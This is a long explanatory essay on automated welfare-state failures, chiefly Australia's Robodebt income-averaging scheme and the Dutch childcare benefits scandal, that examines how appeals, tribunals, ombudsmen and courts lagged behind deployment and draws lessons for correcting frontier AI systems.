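# Automated state failures in which correction lagged deployment, and what they imply for frontier AI

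## How state decisions are corrected, and what automation changes

Governments make millions of decisions a year about individual people: who receives a benefit, how much, and who must repay some of it. An automated decision is one that software makes or effectively settles, with little or no human judgment in the individual case. Welfare agencies took up automation early. Human services account for about a third of government spending in Australia, and the legal scholar Carney (2026) notes in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that a key motive for automating is to hold spending down.

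Several of these systems went badly wrong. In Australia, Robodebt raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients. In the Netherlands, officials demanded that families repay childcare benefits in full, and in Michigan, the MiDAS computer system issued fraud findings against unemployed people. People had a right to appeal in all three cases, but the systems kept running. The reasons matter beyond welfare because policymakers face a similar choice about whether developers may release the most capable AI models before working out how mistakes will be corrected.

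### One debt letter

Suppose a woman in Sydney gets a letter from Centrelink, the Australian benefits service, saying it overpaid her by A$2,000 last year and she must return the money. If the system has made an error, a correction channel is any way she or anyone else can notice, stop or repair it.

The first channel for correcting the decision is the letter. She can check any reasons it gives against her payslips, but if it gives only a total, she has very little to argue with. She can ask Services Australia, the agency that runs Centrelink, for an explanation, which it aims to provide by phone within 14 days. Or she can go straight to a formal review, in which an "authorised review officer" re-examines the facts, the law and the policy, and changes the decision if it is wrong. This is internal review, since the officer works for the agency that sent the letter. The target is 49 days, but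 the agency warns applicants of a long queue. Both steps are free, and she can ask to pause her repayments in the meantime, generally for six months.

If the officer upholds the debt, she can seek external review, meaning reconsideration by a tribunal or court outside the agency. She goes first to the Administrative Review Tribunal (until 2024 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal), whose members can find different facts and substitute their own decision. Australian lawyers call this merits review. If she loses, she may get a second hearing there. She can then appeal to the courts, but only on questions of law. A judge will not normally redo the calculations on her income, but can rule that the method behind them had no legal basis. Such a ruling can matter far more to other people than the tribunal's decision does.

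Other bodies can act even if she never appeals. An ombudsman takes complaints and can investigate how an agency behaves in general. An auditor can check a sample of decisions, and so can the agency itself. Carney thinks in-house checks could catch the most errors, and the widest range of them, but he doubts that a department under pressure to save money will act on what it finds. Ombudsmen and auditors mostly report and recommend, while the power to suspend a system usually lies with the agency, a minister or a court.

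The last step is redress, which is what a wronged person receives, such as a reversed decision, repayment, compensation or a cleared record. Services Australia accepts compensation claims for losses that its mistakes cause, but advises people to look into a review first.

### Three separate jobs

If she wins at the tribunal, her debt drops to zero. But the software that produced it is still running, and next week it will generate the same letter for someone with similar payslips. People who got that letter last year and paid still haven't been refunded. Correcting her case, stopping the system, and finding and repairing everyone else's cases are three separate jobs, and success at one is little evidence of success at the others. The word "suspension" obscures this distinction, because pausing her repayments helps her but doesn't slow the production of new debts.

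Stopping a system takes someone with the authority to do it and the willingness to bear the cost. Carney recounts how the British government declined to rebuild Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, after adverse findings about how it assigned earnings to payment periods. The method made entitlements fluctuate for people with irregular pay dates. The government understood the complaint but successfully argued that rebuilding the system would cost too much.

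An agency can repair only the cases it can find, whether or not anyone has contested them. In Australia, the department's files did not mark which debts came from Robodebt. When the royal commission wanted to know how many of these debts had reached the tribunal, staff had to search debt files by hand for suspiciously even runs of fortnightly income. They could not feasibly do the same for internal reviews, and the number of people who asked for one and lost remains unknown.

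Systemic correction means fixing the rule or system behind an error for everyone affected, not just for the person who complained. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) draws a related distinction for AI. It uses "control" for operational measures, taken before or during a system's use, that prevent failures, and "oversight" for governance and whatever happens afterwards, such as detection and remedy. The paper classes appeals to a human reviewer as remedial oversight, and adds that oversight can prevent further failures only through some control. In the case of the debt letter, a tribunal ruling prevents no further errors until someone with access to the software acts on it.

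### Rights on paper and rights in use

Some of the best figures on how far people get along this route come from Britain's Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. Staff at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) make the awards after an assessment, so automation did not cause the patterns in these figures. According to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), by the law reform charity JUSTICE, the DWP made 4.2 million initial decisions between 2013 and September 2020, and claimants asked for an internal review of 23% of them. The award stayed the same in 81% of those reviews. Only 379,630 claimants then appealed to a tribunal, about 9% of the number of initial decisions, although 67% of the appeals that reached a hearing succeeded.

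The later figures show a similar pattern. For initial decisions made from 2021 to 2025, DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) reports that 34% of completed internal reviews led to an appeal. The department conceded 19% of those appeals before the hearing. At hearings, tribunals overturned 3% of all the initial decisions.

Neither the 3% nor the 67% shows how often the department's decisions are wrong. JUSTICE infers from the high success rate that more claimants have wrong decisions and never appeal. That seems correct, but the success rate can't tell us how many there are, because people with strong cases are presumably more likely to persist. Only checking a random sample of unchallenged decisions would give that number.

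JUSTICE heard that many claimants stop after two refusals because they see no point in a third attempt, and that people who lose a benefit often put their energy into applying for a different one. Confusion and fatigue affect people with mental health conditions or learning disabilities most. Scholars of public administration call these difficulties administrative burden, by which they mean the effort of learning how a programme works and complying with it, and the psychological strain of dealing with it.

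Carney calculates that roughly one in 2,000 wrongful Robodebt debts ever reached external review. He partly blames the burden of appealing, since in practice the department made people go through two internal stages when the law required only one. The law also let people go to the tribunal only after the department had made a formal, final decision, and the department often avoided or delayed making one. Another obstacle was that the department did not appeal the cases it lost, so the rulings were not published.

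One in 2,000 is a very low rate for correcting individual cases, but it could still have been enough for systemic correction. A single well-reasoned ruling would do, if the agency had to apply it to everyone in the same position. Agencies often fail to turn rulings into general rules, sometimes for reasons other than bad faith. The DWP told JUSTICE that tribunals' decision notices often contained too little for it to understand why an appeal had succeeded, so it could not collect meaningful feedback from them.

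Earlier channels can also fail unnoticed. Carney distinguishes token notices from notices that people can act on. Even quite late in Robodebt's life, the informed public knew that it used some crude automation, but the details of the method remained obscure even to the experienced lawyers who challenged it in the Federal Court. Human review can also exist in name only. It should mean that a person checks an individual outcome and has the information and authority to change it. Manheim and Homewood warn that an employee whose job is to approve a result the computer has already reached provides only a veneer of oversight. In their account, the basic requirement is the ability to detect failures, which a signature at the end of the process does not provide.

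### The arithmetic of delay

All of this was true of paper files and human clerks. What automation changes first is the number of people on the receiving end while correction takes its time. A rough formula captures it:

wrongful outcomes before a halt = decisions per week × error rate × (weeks to detect + weeks to halt)

The sum in brackets is the correction lag, the time from a system's first wrongful outcomes until it stops producing them. Repair is measured separately and often takes much longer.

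Suppose an agency gets 25% of its decisions wrong, and takes 110 weeks to discover this and another 40 to stop. If its staff make 400 decisions a week, 100 of them are wrong, and the agency makes 15,000 wrong decisions over the 150 weeks. With software making 20,000 decisions a week at the same error rate and with the same lag, 5,000 are wrong each week and 750,000 in total. The total is 50 times larger only because the software makes decisions 50 times as fast. These speeds are close to those Carney gives for Robodebt, which went from about 20,000 debts a year by hand to 20,000 a week.

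The faster agency would have to detect and halt the error within three weeks to limit wrongful outcomes to the original 15,000. The official target for the Sydney woman's internal review, which would give her only a first answer, is seven weeks. In that time, a system of this speed and accuracy would produce another 35,000 wrongful outcomes.

The formula treats volume and lag as independent, but they probably aren't, because more errors produce more complaints, which ought to speed up detection. At Carney's rate of one in 2,000, a wrongful case from the slow agency would reach the tribunal about once every 20 weeks, while the fast agency would produce two or three a week. Anyone who compared the fast agency's cases would spot the pattern within a couple of months. Software also tends to make the same mistake every time, so one change to the code can end it everywhere, whereas clerks need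 retraining. These advantages depend on somebody collecting the complaints and being free to act on them, and without that the extra complaints mostly lengthen the queue.

The formula also ignores severity, counting a A$40 miscalculation and a false finding of fraud as one outcome each. It counts outcomes rather than people, so 750,000 could mean 750,000 people wronged once or 150,000 people wronged five times. The second is arguably worse, because the person who receives the fifth debt has already spent their savings on the first four. Nor does the formula distinguish money that an agency can return from irreversible harm, such as a lost home or a breakdown in someone's health.

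That last omission matters for rollback, a return to an earlier system or state. Rollback involves stopping new harm and undoing past harm, and the first is usually much easier. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) notes that restoring a self-modifying AI agent's old configuration does not reverse irreversible actions the agent has already taken in the world. A fallback is the process or version that takes over when a system is switched off, such as clerks with files or last year's model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) urges AI developers to define fallbacks for their customers in advance, because customers may come to depend on a new model's abilities. A frontier system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, together with the products and agents built on it. California's SB 53,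 a 2025 law reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025), defines a "frontier model" more narrowly, as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A government system is deployed when its output first affects a real case. Under SB 53, a developer deploys an AI model once it lets anyone else use, alter or copy it, or build it into other software, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company can therefore use a model heavily in-house without having deployed it in this sense. *Deployment corrections* confines its proposals to models that a developer or another upstream party can still restrict, since restrictions are largely unenforceable once anyone can download a copy.

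## Robodebt: averaged incomes and unpublished tribunal rulings in Australia

Many Australians who receive a working-age benefit also do part-time or casual work. They report their earnings to Centrelink every fortnight, and their benefit falls as their earnings rise. Their employers report the same wages to the Australian Taxation Office. Officials have long compared the two sets of records to find people who under-reported their income and were overpaid.

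Before 2015, a mismatch only started an inquiry. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, by the judge Kyrou (2024), explains that a compliance officer took the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, and often asked the recipient and the employer for more information. Officers carried out about 20,000 of these reviews a year, according to the royal commission's July 2023 report on the scheme, whose overview the legal blog Barnold Law reproduces in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

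In 2015 the Department of Human Services, which then ran Centrelink, began automating its checks for welfare overpayments. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the process. A computer took a person's annual pay from tax data and divided it evenly across the year's fortnights. If this average exceeded what the person had reported for a fortnight, the department inferred that they had concealed income and asked them to prove otherwise. If they couldn't, it demanded repayment. The calculations went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so people could need five-year-old payslips.

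Officers stopped asking employers for information. The department treated silence, or an explanation it found unsatisfactory, as enough to establish a debt. It also added a 10% "recovery fee", on the assumption that the recipient was at fault. Kyrou notes that most cases ran from start to finish without human involvement. Centrelink deducted repayments from people's current benefits, used debt collectors against those who did not respond, and often took tax refunds. Schneider points out in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the letters made it harder to object, since they gave no reasons for the debt and, for some periods, no telephone number.

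### A debt from nothing

Suppose a man earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses his job, and claims a benefit for the other 13. He truthfully reports no income while claiming, so he owes nothing. The tax office has a single figure for his income that year, A$26,000. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 each, including the 13 in which he earned nothing.

Real income tests are more complicated, but suppose Centrelink takes 50 cents off the benefit for every dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight. The averaged figures then imply that it overpaid him by A$425 in every fortnight he claimed:

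13 × 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$150) = A$5,525

With the 10% fee, the department would ask him for A$6,077.50.

A woman who earned A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights, claimed the benefit for 13 of them, and told Centrelink she had no income would also have an annual total of A$26,000. She would actually owe A$5,525. The annual total alone can't distinguish these two people, and the department had removed the step that could, which was phoning the employer.

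The man's situation is ordinary. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar who analysed the scheme's data for the royal commission, describes a near-identical case in The Conversation, of someone who worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student payment. He also cites official statistics from 2014 showing that around 53% of casual workers had pay that varied from one pay period to the next. According to Carney, the departments already held data that contradicted the assumption of stable incomes.

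Carney's figure of 20,000 debts a week, compared with 20,000 a year by hand, can only describe the scheme's busiest periods, because at that rate the department would have raised all 794,000 debts in 40 weeks. Services Australia's *Robodebt class action* dates the debts from July 2015 to November 2019, an average of about 3,500 a week, or roughly nine times the manual rate. The true multiple may be higher, since the royal commission's overview counts the earlier 20,000 as reviews, and some reviews presumably found no debt. The debts fell on 526,000 people.

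### The advice that came first

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, asked its own lawyers about averaging before the scheme began. According to Kyrou, they advised in December 2014 that the department had to rely on the income a person actually received in each fortnight, and that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. The legal magazine LSJ dates the advice to November and reports that the royal commission found no evidence that anyone passed it to Human Services at the time.

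The royal commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, knew by March 2015 that the plan involved averaging and that Social Services considered this unlawful. Yet the proposal that went to the cabinet's spending committee on 25 March mentioned neither averaging nor a legal obstacle. The plan was included in one of 51 social services proposals for that year's budget, and the committee approved it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the submission to the committee.

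In most automated failures, part of the correction lag is spent detecting the error. Here, lawyers had identified the error about seven months before the first debts, so the entire lag came after it was known. Legal advice is a weak way to correct errors because it works only on people who want to follow it or have to show it to someone else. The officials who drafted the cabinet proposal left the advice out. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that any legal advice on whether a budget proposal needs new legislation go to cabinet ministers with the proposal.

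### Hundreds of rulings that nobody could read

People who disputed a debt and lost their internal review could appeal to the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. These hearings were private, and the applicant was normally the only party present. The tribunal usually published its second-tier decisions but did not publish first-tier ones.

Between 2016 and 2022, first-tier members made 431 decisions that questioned the legal basis for averaging and about 114 that accepted it in the circumstances of the case, according to royal commission figures cited in Kyrou's speech. Some of the 431 held that debts based on averages were unlawful, while in others the member was simply not satisfied that the department had calculated the amount correctly.

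One of the strongest rulings came in March 2017, when Terry Carney, a law professor who also sat on the tribunal, held that averaged annual pay could not prove an overpayment or create a legal debt. He had required the department to make submissions on particular questions of law and invited it to the hearing. It did not attend, and its written submissions did not address two of his questions or consider whether averaging was lawful. Carney's academic work on Robodebt is therefore partly a participant's account.

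The department's lawyers found no grounds to challenge his ruling and no error of law in the other adverse rulings they reviewed. It is hard to see how the department could accept this and keep averaging incomes, because if a ruling that the method is unlawful contains no legal error, the method is unlawful.

The department answered that not every member of the tribunal agreed. This was true, and a first-tier ruling settled only the case in front of the member. Still, 79% of the 545 decisions went against averaging, and the department could have resolved the disagreement by appealing one of them to the second tier, but it never did. In May 2018 an internal recommendation against one such appeal explained that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme.

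The department also did not mention Carney's ruling to the tribunal in later cases, although its duty of fair dealing in litigation required it to. Each new applicant therefore had to make the argument from scratch, before a member who might never have heard of the ruling. Within the department, nobody told the secretary, its most senior official, about the adverse decisions. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews, admitted to the royal commission that she had never read Carney's ruling, as The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports. An agency can correct a wrong rule even if the public does not know about it, but only if rulings against the rule reach the people who apply it.

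Applying for tribunal review did not always stop debt collection during the review. Barnold Law (2022) quotes evidence to a Senate committee about a woman with a brain injury who kept getting calls demanding repayment, even though her record stated that recovery should pause during her tribunal review. An advocate was first told that the calls were probably a scam, and then that a computer was making them and staff could not override it.

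Carney's estimate that about one debt in 2,000 reached external review is roughly right. The 431 decisions that questioned averaging amount to about one for every 1,840 of the 794,000 debts. Including the 114 decisions that accepted averaging raises the rate to about one in 1,460. Many people had several debts, so the rate per person was higher. If every decision concerned a different person, about one affected person in 965 got a ruling.

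All of these ratios leave out people who disputed a debt without getting a tribunal decision. Some persuaded Centrelink with payslips, some won or gave up at internal review, and some may have withdrawn an appeal. The ratios are therefore a good guide to how rarely the tribunal ruled on a Robodebt debt, but not to how rarely people objected. The count of decisions also runs to 2022, so some of the decisions may have come too late to serve as a warning.

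The royal commission concluded that the Administrative Review Council, which was responsible for monitoring the whole system of administrative law, could have followed the unpublished rulings and reported on them to the Attorney-General. But the government had stopped funding the council in the 2015–16 budget, which also introduced Robodebt. Kyrou thinks a working council would probably have publicly recommended ending the scheme. Ministers might not have listened, given how they responded to other critics. The tribunal's replacement must now publish its significant rulings.

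### A pause and a restart

By the end of 2016 the scheme had drawn heavy public criticism, including suggestions that averaging was unlawful. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the department paused the system in January 2017. This was the best chance to end Robodebt early, because someone with the authority to stop the software had done so. But the department used the pause to deal with recipients' complaints about the process and left averaging in place.

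Carney issued his ruling in March, while the system was paused. In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which had opened an investigation on its own initiative, concluded that the system was operating consistently with legislation and policy. The department then restarted the system.

Deception explains part of the Ombudsman's mistake. The royal commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, met the Ombudsman's staff in January 2017 and did not tell them about the 2014 advice. The Ombudsman later received that advice together with new advice from 2017, which the commission found was incorrect and had been influenced by pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. The accompanying explanation was that the old warning no longer applied because Human Services had changed its plans since 2014, but the plans had not changed. The officials deliberately withheld the 2014 instructions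 to the lawyers, which would have revealed this.

Abeyratna (2023), in *Beyond 'quiet criticism'*, puts more weight on the Ombudsman's own choices. Citing the royal commission's report, he notes that the office doubted the scheme's legal basis and had the power to seek its own legal advice and demand documents and witnesses, but examined only how the department designed and delivered the scheme. In 2019 it let a departmental official read a draft of a follow-up report, and the official suggested deleting comments about legality.

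Both explanations are probably right, but the second matters more for anyone designing oversight. Whether averaging was lawful depended on the wording of a public statute, so the Ombudsman could have got an independent legal opinion no matter what the departments were hiding. Instead, the office relied on the departments' account of the law. This was arguably worse than not investigating at all, because the department could then cite an independent finding that the scheme was lawful.

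### Amato

The political process didn't stop the scheme either. According to Carney, ministers deflected the #NotMyDebt social media campaign, and parliamentary committees lacked both the staff and the expert submissions they needed to find the legal flaw.

A test case in the Federal Court, *Amato v Commonwealth*, stopped the practice, although it formally concerned only one person's debt. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. In November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averages. The court made its order on 27 November, after the Commonwealth had admitted that the debt was unlawful, and held that averaged income was not enough to establish an overpayment. In Carney's summary, the department had no evidence that could prove the debt,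 which made its decision legally irrational.

The order came after the announcement, so it did not cause the shutdown. Abeyratna attributes the shutdown to the scale of the legal problem and the political pressure the case created. The government probably acted because it had to defend averaging in open court, an exposure the department had avoided at the tribunal. The last iteration of the scheme ended in June 2020.

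The correction lag was about 52 months, from July 2015 to November 2019, and 32 of those months came after Carney's ruling. At the scheme's average rate, the department would have raised more than 400,000 further debts in those 32 months, but this is only a rough estimate because the weekly numbers varied widely.

In Abeyratna's view, the court acted so late on Robodebt mainly because courts have to wait for somebody to bring a dispute. But a ruling need not take years. Carney recalls *Green v Daniels*, a 1977 case about the refusal of unemployment payments to school-leavers over the summer, which the High Court decided within months. A suitable Robodebt case took much longer to reach a judge, and the department had strong reasons to prevent one from doing so.

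Carney's greater worry is that courts may have no grounds to stop a future system that complies with the law but still makes large numbers of factual or mathematical mistakes. The Federal Court could end Robodebt because averaging was illegal. The tribunal can correct factual errors, but in Robodebt its corrections applied only to individual cases.

### Refunds and compensation

In May 2020, about six months after the halt, the government said it would refund A$721 million on 470,000 debts, affecting 373,000 people, according to nestegg, a personal finance site. Most of the refunds arrived in late 2020, according to Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*. By then, someone who had repaid a debt in 2016 had been without the money for about four years.

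The class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, was about what else the government owed these people. Katherine Prygodicz had twice faced demands for a debt of more than A$14,000, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Under the first settlement, the government added A$112 million to the refunds and dropped a further A$398 million in debts. The Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021, and Justice Murphy called Robodebt "a massive failure of public administration".

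People received the A$112 million in September 2022. Services Australia (2022) explains that individual payments depended on how much people had repaid and how long they had been without that money. The payments were in effect interest, with nothing extra for someone who had gone without food or become ill with worry.

The royal commission then uncovered evidence that the 2021 settlement had not taken into account, including attempts by officials to mislead investigations. In September 2024 the law firm Gordon Legal appealed, and the government agreed to a second settlement, of A$548.5 million. Justice Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. It includes A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million to run the payment scheme. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000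 registered claimants, so the compensation averages about A$3,800 each.

That is about a quarter of the 526,000 people who received debts. People had to register, and Services Australia (2025) warned that anyone who missed the 6 March 2026 deadline would get nothing, though the court scheme later accepted late registrations until 15 May. Not all of the 526,000 were necessarily eligible, but some eligible people surely failed to register. The administrative burden that kept people from appealing may well have kept them from claiming too. Redress that depends on an application tends to miss the people who were least able to challenge the original decision.

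As of 21 October 2026, Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gave no confirmed payment date for any of the new compensation. Claimants can choose a fixed payment, which Gordon Legal expects to make between October 2026 and March 2027, or an individual assessment, with payments from mid-2028. Some people will therefore still be waiting 13 years after the first debts and more than eight years after the system stopped.

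The government has promised that Robodebt compensation recipients will keep the full amount. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* announced exemptions from tax, from income tests for benefits, and from rules that let the government recover money out of compensation. Without these exemptions, the government could take back part of what it pays. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that Parliament passed a first bill on 17 September 2026. The income tax exemption is to follow in separate legislation before the end of the 2026–27 financial year.

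Carney, citing the royal commission, reports that the government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion. Adding the A$112 million and the A$548.5 million brings the cost to about A$2.4 billion. The scheme, which the government introduced to save money, has therefore cost it far more than stopping early would have.

Payments cannot repair all of the harm. Rhys Cauzzo and Jarrad Madgwick died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices. The New Daily (2026) reports that when Justice Beach approved the settlement, he thanked their mothers for their perspectives and criticised officials as "insulated and detached" from the consequences of their actions.

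### Findings against officials

The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed section of its report. In March 2026 the NACC found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Withnell by misleading the officials preparing the cabinet submission and Wilson by misleading the Ombudsman. It found that the other four, including Scott Morrison, the former social services minister who later became prime minister, had not engaged in corrupt conduct as the law defines it.

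The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because it concluded that the admissible evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Its own findings were made on the balance of probabilities, and key admissions from its investigation cannot be used in a criminal trial. The findings against the two officials came more than six years after the scheme stopped raising debts from averaged income alone, and nearly nine years after the Ombudsman declared the scheme lawful.

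## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: full repayment demands upheld by the courts

Robodebt lasted partly because hardly anyone could read the tribunal's rulings against it. Dutch parents could take a childcare benefit debt to the country's highest administrative court, which published its rulings. For years that court agreed with the government that a small shortfall could cost a family a whole year's benefit.

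The benefit covers part of what parents pay for registered childcare, and lower earners receive more. About 583,000 households receive it, according to the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020). Toeslagen, then the benefits department of the tax administration, paid it in advance, within eight weeks of an application and before anyone could check the claim. It settled the final amount after the year ended. Politicians chose this design knowing it relied on trust. Its weakness was that mistakes became debts, often long after the family had spent the money.

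The design also attracted fraud. In one notorious case, a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. Politicians had been pushing Toeslagen towards fraud control since 2011, and this case pushed it further in that direction.

### From a €329 gap to a €9,971 debt

Toeslagen's largest check on parents was a routine letter to anyone whose childcare provider had sent in no annual statement, or one that differed significantly from the parent's claim. It sent an average of about 193,000 of these letters a year between 2007 and 2018, according to *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Palmen (Financiën)* (2026), by Sandra Palmen, the state secretary in charge of repairing the damage. About 87% of parents replied to the letter or a reminder, which leaves some 25,000 a year with no recorded reply. Staff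 also checked unusually large claims, claims that a risk model picked out, and parents who used a childcare agency under investigation.

Until October 2019, a rule unrelated to software allowed caseworkers to reject an entire claim, stop the benefit and demand the money back if they found that a document was missing or that the parents had not paid a small part of their own contribution. The finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën) described this rule to parliament in its *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021).

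Suppose a couple's childcare costs €12,000 a year and their benefit is €9,971, the average in the childcare cases that the risk model selected from 2014 to 2019 (Toeslagen, *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling*, 2024). The other figures are invented. The couple must pay the remaining €2,029 themselves but can prove that they paid only €1,700, which leaves a gap of €329.

Under the strict rule, they owe all €9,971. If Toeslagen had instead scaled the benefit to the €11,671 of costs that someone demonstrably paid, they would owe:

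€9,971 − (€9,971 ÷ €12,000) × €11,671 ≈ €273

Under the strict rule, the couple would owe about 36 times as much for the same gap. A standard payment plan normally ran for 24 months, so they would have to pay €415 a month, just after losing a benefit worth €831 a month. They might also owe money for another year. In 22% of the childcare cases in *Data-analyse*, Toeslagen also changed the benefit for the year before or after.

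A family that could not afford the standard repayment plan could ask for a personal one based on what it could pay. Staff refused the request if they decided that the debt had arisen through "intent or gross negligence". The tax administration could then collect by force, which sometimes left the family below subsistence level. In some cases it also refused to take part in a voluntary debt settlement.

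The ministry admits that staff often applied this label with too little evidence, or too readily once a debt passed a certain size. At times, a large enough debt led to the label automatically. This was circular, because the strict rule had made the debt large. A couple who could not account for €329 might look like serious fraudsters because of a €9,971 debt that the department itself had created. Of the 26,054 childcare cases that the model selected, 3,085 (about 12%) ended with the label and only 136 with a fine.

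### What the risk model did

Toeslagen ran its risk classification model every month from April 2013 to November 2019, shortly before paying out benefits. The model scored each new or amended application from 0 to 1 for the risk that it contained an error. Staff had trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications, and it used a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare location. It also used indicators in combination, such as the number of people registered at an address and the number of children there, because two people at one address might be a single parent and a child or two adults with no children.

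The highest-scoring applications went to caseworkers, who in principle checked every one that scored above 0.8 and then the next highest. One employee told Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that staff received the top 100. If that meant 100 a month, it can't have been true for the whole of 2014 to 2019, when the 26,054 childcare cases averaged about 360 a month.

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Applicants without it got a higher score, though never by enough to trigger a check on its own. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, and it treated dual nationals as Dutch. Toeslagen said it had used the indicator since 2013, and surviving records confirm its use from March 2016. Toeslagen dropped the indicator in October 2018 because retraining showed that nationality no longer helped to predict errors. That was almost two years before the regulator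 ruled that using the indicator was unlawful and discriminatory.

In April 2022 the ministry disclosed that the model also used another indicator linked to nationality: how long an applicant had held a Dutch citizen service number, as a measure of how long they had been in the country (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2022). The people the model selected were disproportionately single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality.

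A caseworker then examined the application by hand. During the review, new applicants had to wait for their money, while people who had reported a change kept receiving their old amount. The caseworker could not see which indicators had produced the score, but could ask for evidence and let the claim stand. Of the 26,054 childcare cases, staff stopped the benefit in 39%, reduced it in 24%, left it unchanged in 30% and raised it in 7%. Caseworkers made these decisions themselves and evidently did not just follow the score, but the rule they applied could turn a minor finding into a ruinous debt.

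Many accounts nevertheless say that an algorithm accused the parents of fraud. The summary of Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) encourages this reading. It describes the model, the pressure on officials to recover enough money to pay for their own work, and the secrecy around the system, then continues, "As a result, a national scandal ensued". Later, the report more carefully calls the model a small but important part of the affair.

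By early 2024 the government had recognised 4,451 of the 20,022 people in the childcare selections as victims, at least provisionally. That is about a tenth of the 44,000 people who have received compensation. The comparison is rough, because the selection figures leave out 2013 and some people may have been recognised later, but most victims must have got into trouble in some way other than through these selections.

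Toeslagen also examined whether staff treated people selected by the model more harshly than others. For *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), its caseworkers reviewed 2,400 old files, and two outside professors supervised the design and results. The caseworkers compared 600 childcare cases selected by the model with 600 that staff had checked only because the benefit was high, and found no sign of harsher treatment. Excluding a subsample made up entirely of recognised victims, 146 of 500 people in the model's group had been recognised as victims, compared with 145 of 500 in the other group.

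This is good evidence that the handling was similar, but it doesn't exonerate the model. The researchers sampled equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and increased benefits from both groups, so they could not have discovered that one group lost its benefits more often. They also didn't examine whether the model had selected the right people. The model selected who would face the strict rule, and its selection was discriminatory. It probably also learned from that rule, because staff retrained it on applications they had judged correct or incorrect. When a caseworker rejected a whole claim over a small gap, the model could learn to select similar families.

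### Group investigations, the blacklist and SyRI

Some of the worst treatment came from group investigations. In 2013 the tax administration set up a team called CAF to look for organisers of benefit fraud, and the team mostly investigated childcare agencies. Toeslagen could then check every parent who used an agency, regardless of their own records. In 2014 it stopped the benefits of parents at a childminding agency in Eindhoven before assessing their individual claims.

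Nationality was also a factor. In July 2013 an official requested a monthly count of applicants by nationality, to detect unusual activity in particular groups. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could not establish how often anyone ran the query, because the employee concerned had deleted the queries, citing privacy rules.

The ministry told parliament in December 2021 that these investigations made no use of the risk model. Four months later, after questions from journalists, it admitted that a screening team which helped launch the investigations had been adding the model's scores to its assessments. The consultancy PwC later concluded that this wider use of the scores had not directly led Toeslagen to cut or stop anyone's benefit.

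The tax administration's fraud blacklist, the FSV, was a separate database in which staff registered suspicions by hand. Toeslagen also put about half the people it had registered there on a watchlist, which sent all their later applications and changes to a caseworker. The ministry can't explain why Toeslagen put some people on the watchlist and not others. The FSV had no automatic link to the risk model, although staff had used cases from the FSV's predecessor to train the model's first version. The tax administration switched the FSV off in February 2020.

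SyRI, which often appears in accounts of the scandal, was a different system and did not decide anyone's childcare benefit. It belonged to the social affairs ministry and combined data from several agencies to flag possible fraud in selected neighbourhoods. A court in The Hague ruled in February 2020 that the law authorising it violated the right to privacy.

### Objections and warnings

A parent who lost the benefit could file an objection with Toeslagen and then go to court. In cases that began with the risk model, an objection took 118 days on average, and a court appeal took another 292. Parents in the Eindhoven case waited far beyond the legal time limits.

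People who objected often succeeded, but few tried. *Resultaten* reviewed 600 childcare files selected by the model, in which 67 people had objected or asked for a revision and 46 had succeeded at least in part. Across all the model's childcare selections, about 15,000 people lost some or all of their benefit, 1,559 objected and 200 went to court.

Many parents may not have understood what was at stake. Staff were supposed to send a letter asking for evidence, then a reminder, and stop the benefit only after the reminder's deadline. In the sample, 221 of the 448 parents who got the first letter did not reply in full, and only 71 of those 221 got a reminder. Some teams sent the reminder and stopped the benefit at the same time, which was illegal. As in Robodebt, failing to reply counted against the recipient. According to Amnesty International, parents who asked what was wrong with their claim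 often got no answer.

Because the files were incomplete, parents could not rebut evidence they had never seen, and judges could not weigh it. The problem has continued since the policy ended. In a 2026 debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, one member complained that officials still had documents they were not sharing with the victims.

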